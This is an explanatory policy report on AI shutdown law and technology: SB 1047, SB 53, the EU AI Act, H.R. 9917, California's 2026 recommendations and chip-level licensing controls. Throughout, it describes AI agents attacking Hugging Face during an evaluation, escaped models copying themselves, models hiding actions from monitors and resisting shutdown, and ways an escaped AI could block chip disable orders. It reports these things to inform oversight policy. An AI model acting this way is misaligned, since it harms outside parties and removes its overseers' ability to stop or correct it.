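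## California's SB 1047 and its full-shutdown requirement

In 2024 California came close to requiring a shutdown mechanism for the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 on February 7. Under its final text, before starting to train a large model, a developer would have needed a working way to shut it down. The legislature passed the bill in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

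People called the shutdown clause a "kill switch" almost from the start. The law firm Benesch used the phrase in *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), published eight days after the bill appeared, and a state Senate committee used it in April. In SB 1047's case, the phrase meant a developer's ability to stop training and running its own model, by any method the developer chose.

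### What developers had to do

The duty applied only to "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined these as models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

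These thresholds were high for the time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024) estimated that the most advanced models had been trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power set as the threshold.

Before training began, the developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" and write a safety and security protocol describing in detail when it would use that capability. The public would see a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could ask for the full one. Requiring this before training was sensible, since models can cause trouble during training, as in OpenAI's September 2026 incident.

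The bill required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If a power company relied on the model to run its grid, for example, the developer would have to consider how the shutdown would affect the grid. The bill did not forbid a shutdown in that case or explain how to weigh the danger of disruption against the danger of leaving the model running.

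The bill left much else to the developer. It set no time limit for "promptly" and required no drill. Developers chose their own conditions for a shutdown but would have been legally required to follow their protocol as written, which gave them a reason to keep those conditions narrow. They also faced some pressure to write broader conditions, because a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of similar companies.

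Enforcement would have been fairly weak until a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, but the attorney general could have sought fines only for violations that met that condition. The fines would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. A developer with no shutdown mechanism would therefore have faced no fine for that alone, although the attorney general could have asked a court to order it to comply.

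### What counted as a full shutdown

The final definition had three parts, and a full shutdown had to stop all of them:

- **Training:** "the training of a covered model".
- **The model itself:** "a covered model controlled by a developer".
- **Its derivatives:** "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer".

Derivatives included exact copies, copies changed without fine-tuning (for example, by adding tools or removing safeguards), and copies combined with other software. An agent would normally fall into the last group because it combines a model with a harness.

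The bill also covered some fine-tuned copies, but the wording looks like a mistake. It included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, that leaves out a copy fine-tuned for $50,000, unless someone had also combined it with other software. The drafters probably meant to include cheap fine-tuning, since they treated expensive fine-tuning as creating a new model.

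The definition required only that the model stop operating, so the developer could keep the weights.

The bill never defined "controlled", which matters for copies on other companies' machines. Earlier drafts expressly included computers that someone else provided remotely by agreement, such as rented cloud servers, but the final text dropped that wording. A developer probably controls a copy it runs on rented servers, but it is less clear whether it controls a copy that a cloud company runs and sells to its own customers.

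### The separate duty on computing clusters

The bill also put a duty on companies that rented out "computing clusters", defined as groups of linked machines that could be used for AI training, had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, reaching the 10^26 operations of a covered model would take about 11.6 days.

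If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the computing cluster's operator to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and keep records for seven years. The operator also had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources used to train or run models under the customer's control. This would have let a second company stop a model if the developer could not or would not.

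But the bill did not specify when the operator should act, or whether it should act on its own judgment. The penalties were also small for companies of this size: up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations.

### How the definition changed between drafts

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendments between March and August. Four versions show how the shutdown definition changed.

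| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | The model and all its copies and derivatives on machines in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" | It did not say which person |
| June 5 | The same, but only on machines held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for models under standard public licenses | The exception was hard to understand |
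| June 20 | Any of: training, "a covered model", or derivatives controlled by a developer | "A covered model" had no limit based on control |
| August 22 and final | All of: training, and models and derivatives controlled by a developer | Escaped copies fell outside it |

The June 20 version was also flawed because it used "any of" for the three, so a developer could have argued that halting training alone was a full shutdown. The final version changed "any of" to "all of".

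Under the April draft from the California Legislature, a developer could avoid the duty to be ready for a shutdown by certifying that its model would not have dangerous capabilities. The June amendments removed that exemption. The March version of the cluster rule called for a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), but the final version had no such condition.

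The August amendments reduced the state's own role. Earlier versions of the bill let the attorney general ask a court to order a full shutdown, or even the deletion of a model and its weights, after harm or an imminent threat. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amended bill no longer named these remedies. A court could still have issued an injunction, possibly one ordering a shutdown, but Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

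The June version would also have created a state office to advise on which AI events might justify a state of emergency and what the governor could then order. The August amendments removed the office from the bill and moved only some of its work to another agency. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists that agency's duties as setting computing thresholds, regulating auditors and issuing voluntary safety guidance, but does not include emergency planning.

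### Would it have ended open-weight releases?

The most prominent objection to the clause was that if the law required a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model, the developer could comply only by never publishing the weights. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, argued that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI for this reason. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument and called the June 5 exception "altogether insufficient".

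The Assembly committee replied that developers needed a shutdown capability only for models they controlled. It said the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch. Its amendments were meant to let developers put the shutdown mechanism in the hardware that runs a model, without changing the model itself.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary broadly sympathetic to the bill, listed the kill-switch claim among four major misrepresentations by opponents, but called Li's version "more ambiguous" than the others. Li spoke out after the June 20 amendment, which limited the shutdown duty for derivatives, including exact copies, to those the developer controlled. But the amendment also applied the duty to "a covered model" without that limit, which could have included a model whose weights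 were already public.

Li's objection was therefore reasonable at the time. Brookings is less convincing when it says that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required developer control. The June 5 version came close, but the April draft referred only to "a person", which the bill defined as almost any individual or organization outside government. The text did not make clear whether this included strangers who had downloaded a model, though supporters could say it was never meant to.

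The August wording made clear that the shutdown duty did not apply to copies of published weights that other people ran, because those copies were outside the developer's control. The clause therefore did not ban open-weight models.

Other parts of the bill could still have discouraged such releases. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, and required them to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. As Brookings notes, people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might have found some releases careless. This gives open-weight advocates a better argument against the bill, but it concerns the decision to publish a dangerous model, and ordinary negligence law might have led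 to the same result.

Some supporters had the opposite complaint. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the bill had always been meant to exempt copies held by other people, but argued that the exemption undermined its safety purpose because no one can shut down an open-weight model. A developer that publishes a model's weights still has a duty to stop its own copies, but a full shutdown is then much less useful. The bill's only remedy was to prevent dangerous releases.

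### Other arguments about the clause

Brookings also called two of the critics' claims misrepresentations: that developers would have to guarantee that a model could never cause a catastrophe, and that they could go to jail for perjury if they were wrong. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it said did not mean certainty, and perjury requires a deliberate lie. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed the perjury penalty.

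The remaining claim was that the bill would burden startups, small businesses and academics. This is mostly wrong because of the bill's cost thresholds. A startup that used someone else's model, or fine-tuned one for less than $10 million, would not have needed a full-shutdown capability. It might still have lost access to the model if the developer carried out a full shutdown, and the infrastructure clause did not require the developer to consider ordinary business losses.

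The Chamber of Commerce also called the bill's requirements vague, impractical and possibly "technically infeasible". The claim of infeasibility is hard to accept for the final shutdown clause, because stopping every copy on a developer's own servers can be difficult but is a normal engineering problem. The charge of vagueness is more persuasive, since two companies could disagree about whether "promptly" meant five minutes or five days. The section-by-section summary presents the freedom to choose a method as an advantage, and it probably is, but the bill could have kept that freedom and still set a time limit.

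### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) gives the governor's reasons for rejecting the bill but does not mention the shutdown clause, a kill switch or open-weight models.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need its own rules.

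The point about small models applies to shutdown too, because a model far below the thresholds could still spread. That supports covering more models, but only weakly supports leaving the largest ones without a shutdown requirement. Judging a system by where it is used could also miss a model still in research, like the main one in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. SB 1047 would have applied to such a model even before its training began, if it was large enough.

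Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom chose Li to lead a group of researchers who would propose new safeguards. Li was a leading critic of the shutdown clause, but the appointment does not show that the clause caused the veto. Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, and California returned to the idea of a shutdown duty in 2026.

### Which situations would it have covered?

The clause would have worked best for a model misbehaving on its developer's own servers. The developer would have needed a way to stop it and a written account of when to do so. But if agents were secretly running copies inside the company, a lawyer could use the word "controlled" to argue that the developer owned the machines but did not control those copies. The April draft would have avoided this problem, because it also covered machines in a person's "custody" or "possession".

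The clause would also have applied when agents attacked other companies while their model still ran at the developer, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. It might not have ended that attack any sooner, because OpenAI could already stop its models but was slow to recognize the problem. Written conditions for a shutdown could have helped, since a protocol that counted the takeover of a test service as grounds for one would have required it on July 5, six days before the break-in began. But OpenAI would have written the protocol, and might have reserved a full shutdown for much more serious events. A full shutdown also would not have stopped the small programs that the agents had left on Hugging Face's machines, because they were not copies of the model.

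The developer's shutdown duty did not cover a copy that had escaped in the strict sense. The developer would have had to stop its own copies and, if the escape clearly increased the risk of critical harm, report it to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning about it. In the earlier worked example, 10 copies would have become 640 in that time. The bill gave the attorney general no special power to make the owners of machines running escaped copies shut those machines down.

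The cluster rule could have helped against an escaped copy running in a large commercial data center, but it applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. Even at the highest rental cost given earlier, those 640 copies would need more than two years to spend $100 million with one company. A cloud company that could cut off its biggest customers could presumably cut off smaller ones too, but the bill did not require it to. The rule would have helped even less against copies on hacked office servers or household devices.

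Removing the words "controlled by a developer" would have given the developer a duty it could not carry out, and the open-weight objection would then have been correct. A law meant to stop escaped copies has to place duties on the people who control the hardware, electricity or networks those copies use.

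## Laws and bills since 2024 that require or order AI shutdowns

As of December 2026, no American law requires AI developers to maintain a working way to shut down their models. Lawmakers have proposed several such laws since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and some would let officials order a shutdown. Until one passes, governments must rely on laws that cover only part of the problem or were written for other purposes.

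### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's main law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and managing safety incidents, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). They normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. *SB 53* also provides for developers to give the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Illinois and New York have similar laws.

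SB 53 does not require shutdowns or let any state official order one. It does require developers to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts as one only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could probably have argued that SB 53 did not require a report.

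### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

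The power suits a slow product recall better than an emergency. The Commission can demand documents and test the model first, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting anything. A withdrawal also covers only the European market, so a provider could comply and keep running the model elsewhere. The Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so Article 93 is a poor fit for the unreleased model behind most of the July incident.

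Another part of the Act requires that people overseeing an AI system in a high-risk use, such as hiring, be able to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone these rules. They concern one system in one use, so other copies of the same model could keep running.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has already forced a company to take models offline. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it cut off everyone's access to both models.

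According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the order's legal basis was probably export control. The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a license by sending it a letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. On June 26 the government let Anthropic give a limited set of vetted users access to Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls.

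It was fast, but its legality is less clear, because export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely. In January the House had passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access to controlled technology, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that the existing power was doubtful. No court settled the question, because Anthropic chose to cooperate.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow method that turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

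The order restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them, so a model misbehaving inside the company could have kept running. Officials would need a different power to respond to a real loss of control.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create that power on July 23, 2026. A press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites both the Hugging Face attack and the June order, in which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law".

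The bill is H.R. 9917, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. A company would have to meet three conditions before the law covered it:

- It operates such a system, or another system that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to third parties, for example as an online service.
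- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could change these definitions every year through the department's cybersecurity agency. In doing so, the Secretary would have to consider how developers distribute their model weights, so open-weight models might get separate treatment.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to require each covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The list does not mention training, which SB 1047 expressly named. This is a weakness because "shut down" could be read as not covering a training run.

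The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures for smaller risks. These include slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Moving customers would help a hospital or power company that relied on the model. Like SB 1047, the bill makes disruption to critical infrastructure a factor to consider but doesn't specify how to weigh it.

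### How a Homeland Security order would work

The Secretary could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
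- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The Next Web's description of the bar for government action as high, "at least on paper", fits only the second kind of incident. The other three require no harm. Models quite often pursue goals their developers did not intend, usually in trivial ways, so a Secretary looking for a reason to act could probably find one. The main protection is that the action ordered must be proportionate to the incident.

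However, the Secretary would have to wait until an incident had occurred, even with strong evidence that a model was about to cause one. The sponsors nevertheless describe the power as covering systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to check compliance by audit, inspection or forensic review. The company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would be considered denied. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

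Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations, such as having no shutdown capability, and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. For the largest developers, the fine would be a much smaller share of revenue, but the department could also ask the attorney general to go to court. Minor violations and technical defects that a company corrected within 30 days would not count.

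The bill has no rule about when an order ends. A company could get an order lifted by winning in court or persuading the Secretary, but the bill doesn't require the department to lift one once the danger has passed.

### Could the government have used it in July 2026?

The July incident is a useful test of the bill, partly because the drafters could not have had it in mind. The text that Lieu's office published is date-stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. Suppose the bill had already been law, with its rules in place.

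OpenAI was almost certainly large enough for the bill to apply, and its models probably cost enough to train. It is less clear whether the bill covered the internal research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never offered that model to anyone. The bill applies to a company that "makes such technology available to a third party". OpenAI could argue that "such technology" means that particular model. The government could answer that the phrase means this class of technology, and that a company selling one covered system is covered for all of them.

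The government has the better argument, partly because the revenue test uses the same phrase. If "such technology" meant one particular model, the test would require that model to have earned $500 million in the previous calendar year, and no model could meet that condition in the year of its release. Congress presumably wouldn't want to exempt every new model. Still, a court could find the wording ambiguous, and a one-line amendment covering internal use would remove the doubt.

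GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, may be an easier case. OpenAI's technical report describes it as publicly available, although DW called it a pre-release model on July 24.

OpenAI could also argue that the attack was part of a test. The bill excludes what happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" from all four kinds of incident, and the attack happened during what Semafor described as a cyberoffense evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's production servers were not. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the term covered its benchmark even after the agents had left the environment OpenAI controlled.

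That reading seems strained. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test, and the exclusion makes sense only as a way to let developers provoke bad behavior where it can't hurt anyone. The sponsors also said their bill addressed this incident. The better reading is that the exclusion ended when the agents began attacking outside systems, but the bill's text should say so explicitly.

The government would then have to show that a covered incident had occurred. No one has reported damage close to $100 million, so the most likely ground is a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI might reply that the agents were pursuing the goal it gave them, a good score, by means it did not intend. That argument is weak because the bill's examples of loss of control include a system altering safety restrictions or subverting monitoring without permission.

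So the Secretary could probably have issued an order, but too late to stop the break-in, which ended six days before OpenAI recognized the problem. The bill gives a company 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to report it, so OpenAI's deadline would have fallen in early August, more than a week after it stopped the main model. If the Secretary had acted on OpenAI's public disclosure of July 21, an order might have stopped the main model up to four days sooner. An early audit might also have found the extra version that OpenAI missed until July 29.

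### Senator Kennedy's alternative

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, or shutdown mechanism. The developer, not the government, would operate the switch and decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

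On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request. He argued that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyze prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

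According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul told reporters the next day that trying to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy". He had a point about procedure, but his example of a small prescription program is less convincing against a bill with clear thresholds. Under H.R. 9917, the program's maker would have no duties unless it earned $500 million from a covered model, though the program might stop working if someone shut down the model it runs on.

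The Senate never voted, so the objection does not show that most senators opposed the idea. But Kennedy himself told Fox News that his party's senators had "no appetite" for acting on AI.

### California's proposed shutdown power

Two days after Paul's objection, Newsom returned to the idea of a shutdown requirement. In the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he gave state agencies until November 16 to study several changes to the law, including a kill switch for frontier models, with ongoing checks by independent organizations that the switch works. He also asked for a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the recent loss-of-control incidents. CBS News pointed out in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* that the order did not require companies to install anything.

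The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day of the deadline, and Newsom released it on November 18. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. According to Random Lengths News, the experts were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, three of whom had worked for or advised the federal government.

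The report recommends a shutdown duty for developers and an emergency power for the state. Developers would work with their cloud providers to prepare containment procedures for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent organizations would test these procedures regularly and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. These details come from Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic news report. Involving cloud providers would fill a gap in SB 1047, which left it unclear whether a developer "controlled" the copies a cloud company ran.

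The developer would act first. If it could not or would not contain the danger, state officials could order a halt. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

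This improves on H.R. 9917 because California could act before the harm occurred and its orders would have a defined end. The recommendations also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. The shorter deadline matters because the power to stop an emergency is of little use if the state learns about it two weeks late.

The recommendations are not binding without legislation. Lawmakers can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with them to turn the recommendations into law.

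### The federal bills of late 2026

Attention in Congress has moved toward broader bills that would have the government examine models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsor | How it would stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
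|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Government can block dangerous models, with fewer detailed rules than the other two | Revised bill, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Rep. Don Beyer | Government can block dangerous models | Discussion draft |

The power to block a model's release doesn't necessarily include the power to stop one that is already running. A licensing system like MONITOR's might keep a dangerous model away from the public, but the research model in the July incident had no planned release to block. The FRONTIER Act may go somewhat further. Kyler (2026), in *Legislation to control AI is promising*, describes it as a power to halt the deployment of higher-risk models. Kyler also says the bill would override certain state laws, but Hashim and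 colleagues report that none of the three bills, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. If they are right, California's proposed shutdown power would survive.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government would have to show a foreseeable risk that a model would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people, before it could stop the model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to do so.

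Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That is hard to deny, since two models went offline in one evening in June after a single letter. The bill would at least require the government to prove its case to someone else.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go furthest. It would pause the training and modification of systems above 10^25 operations, and the deployment of unreleased ones, until a new federal department set safety rules. The Senate and House versions went to committees in September, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause as described would not switch off models already in use.

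None of these proposals had become law by early December. H.R. 9917 had been introduced in the House, and Kennedy's bill had not passed the Senate. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The next Congress looks more receptive. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring notes support in both parties for frontier safety bills but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

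### How the designs compare

| Design | Who decides | What triggers action | How anyone verifies the stop | Escaped copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A breach of the model rules or a serious systemic risk | The Commission can demand documents and test the model | Not reached |
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has occurred | The company confirms, then the department audits | Not reached |
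| California's recommendations | The developer first, then state officials | An imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control | Independent organizations test the procedures regularly | Hard to reach, as the report concedes |

H.R. 9917 and the California recommendations complement each other best on verification. H.R. 9917 provides for a check after a shutdown order, which could catch a copy that the company forgot. California's regular tests could reveal problems beforehand, such as a shutdown that takes three hours. A good law would require both, but H.R. 9917 leaves any advance testing to the Secretary's rules. Kennedy's approach relies more on advance testing, because no official would be watching when the company shut down its system.

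All of these designs share SB 1047's gap on escaped copies because they mainly direct the developer to act. H.R. 9917 might apply to a cloud company that sells access to a covered model, since that company also operates the technology and could earn enough from it to qualify. But it would not apply to a business whose servers an AI had taken over. Anthropic's draft lists escape among the dangers that justify a halt, but a halt at the developer would leave the escaped copy running.

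Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This is accurate for everything beyond the developer's servers, but a little unfair to H.R. 9917 and the California report, which both cover how the developer would carry out a shutdown.

### Company or government control

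Companies are in a better practical position than the government to respond to an emergency because they know how their systems fit together, can see the logs, and have staff who can act within minutes. The Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to consult two other officials. A company can also choose a narrower measure than an outsider would know to ask for.

Companies also have reasons to wait, because a shutdown costs them revenue and delays their research, and much of the harm from waiting falls on other people. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff reviewed an early alert and advised that the evaluation could continue. There is no sign that they put profit first, but nobody outside the company had a say in a decision that affected Hugging Face. Kennedy's bill would not help in a case like this, because OpenAI could already stop the evaluation but didn't think it needed to.

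The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Public opinion offers less guidance here than the sponsors of H.R. 9917 suggest. Kennedy's bill would also require that capability, so the poll does not show whether voters want the government to use it.

The main argument against government control is that officials could misuse it for political ends, and the June order gave that argument some support. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that officials were punishing the company, and Sacks's account, if accurate, describes a serious danger. But Commerce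 didn't publish its legal basis or any standard that others could apply to the evidence. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had.

A mistaken shutdown order can do serious harm even when officials act in good faith. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the two models were offline worldwide for 18 days. According to CEPA, the order was meant to keep attackers from using the models, but it also kept network defenders from using them, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), goes much further and argues that a kill switch would itself cause a disaster.

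Because the government evidently has a shutdown power already, it doesn't follow that it should have none. Rasser argues that officials use overly broad measures because they lack both a trusted way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies for the problems they find. A law with defined triggers and quick court review could make misuse harder than it is now, if it also stopped officials from using the export rules instead. Unlike H.R. 9917, Anthropic's draft does this, but it would also make the government wait for a judge in every emergency.

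Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticize the proposals for not specifying who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. California's recommendations come closest to answering all three questions. The developer would act first because it is faster, the state would step in if the developer failed, and a court could suspend the order if the state was wrong. Their weakness is that an official who has to decide within hours will depend largely on what the developer reports, and in July the developer itself took days to understand what its agents had done.

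## Shutdown controls built into AI chips

A shutdown control inside a chip would work the same way no matter who was using the chip. It could therefore stop a copy of an AI system running on hardware its developer doesn't own, which a shutdown order to the developer can't do. Such a control is a kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) that reports on or limits how people use the chip.

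Mechanisms that report an AI chip's location are already in use, but mechanisms that could disable one have only been proposed. Public debate often confuses the two. The main American bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, is about location.

### How a chip would stop itself

The chip would need a small protected component that other software on the machine can't change. The component holds a public key, a number that lets it check digital signatures but not create them. The matching private key stays with whoever issues the licenses, which could be the chip's maker or a government agency. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid, expiring digital license:

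1. The issuer writes a license that names one chip and an expiry date, and signs it with the private key.
2. The owner loads the license onto the chip.
3. The protected component checks the signature, the chip's identity and the date.
4. If everything matches, the chip runs normally until the license expires. If not, the component slows the chip or disables it.

Naming the chip in the license prevents an owner from using the same license on other chips. The expiry date works only if the component has a clock or counter that the owner can't turn back. The component must also reject old firmware, or an owner could reinstall a version that lacks the license check.

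Remote disabling uses the same kind of signature, but the chip runs until it receives a signed order to stop. The order could take effect within seconds, but an AI that controlled the server might be able to block it. A chip that requires a license stops when the license expires, even if no message reaches it.

### What exists and what is only proposed

Remote disabling is familiar from phones, which owners can wipe remotely. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, says in its August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no such feature and should never have one.

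The research organization RAND proposed offline licensing in January 2024. Each license would allow a fixed amount of processing instead of a fixed number of days, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic of the idea. An allowance that lasts 30 days at full load would last 60 days at half load. An escaped AI that ran its chips constantly would use up its licenses sooner, but any chip it kept idle would stay licensed. RAND also suggested limiting which chips can communicate with each other, which would make it harder to link stolen chips to run a large model.

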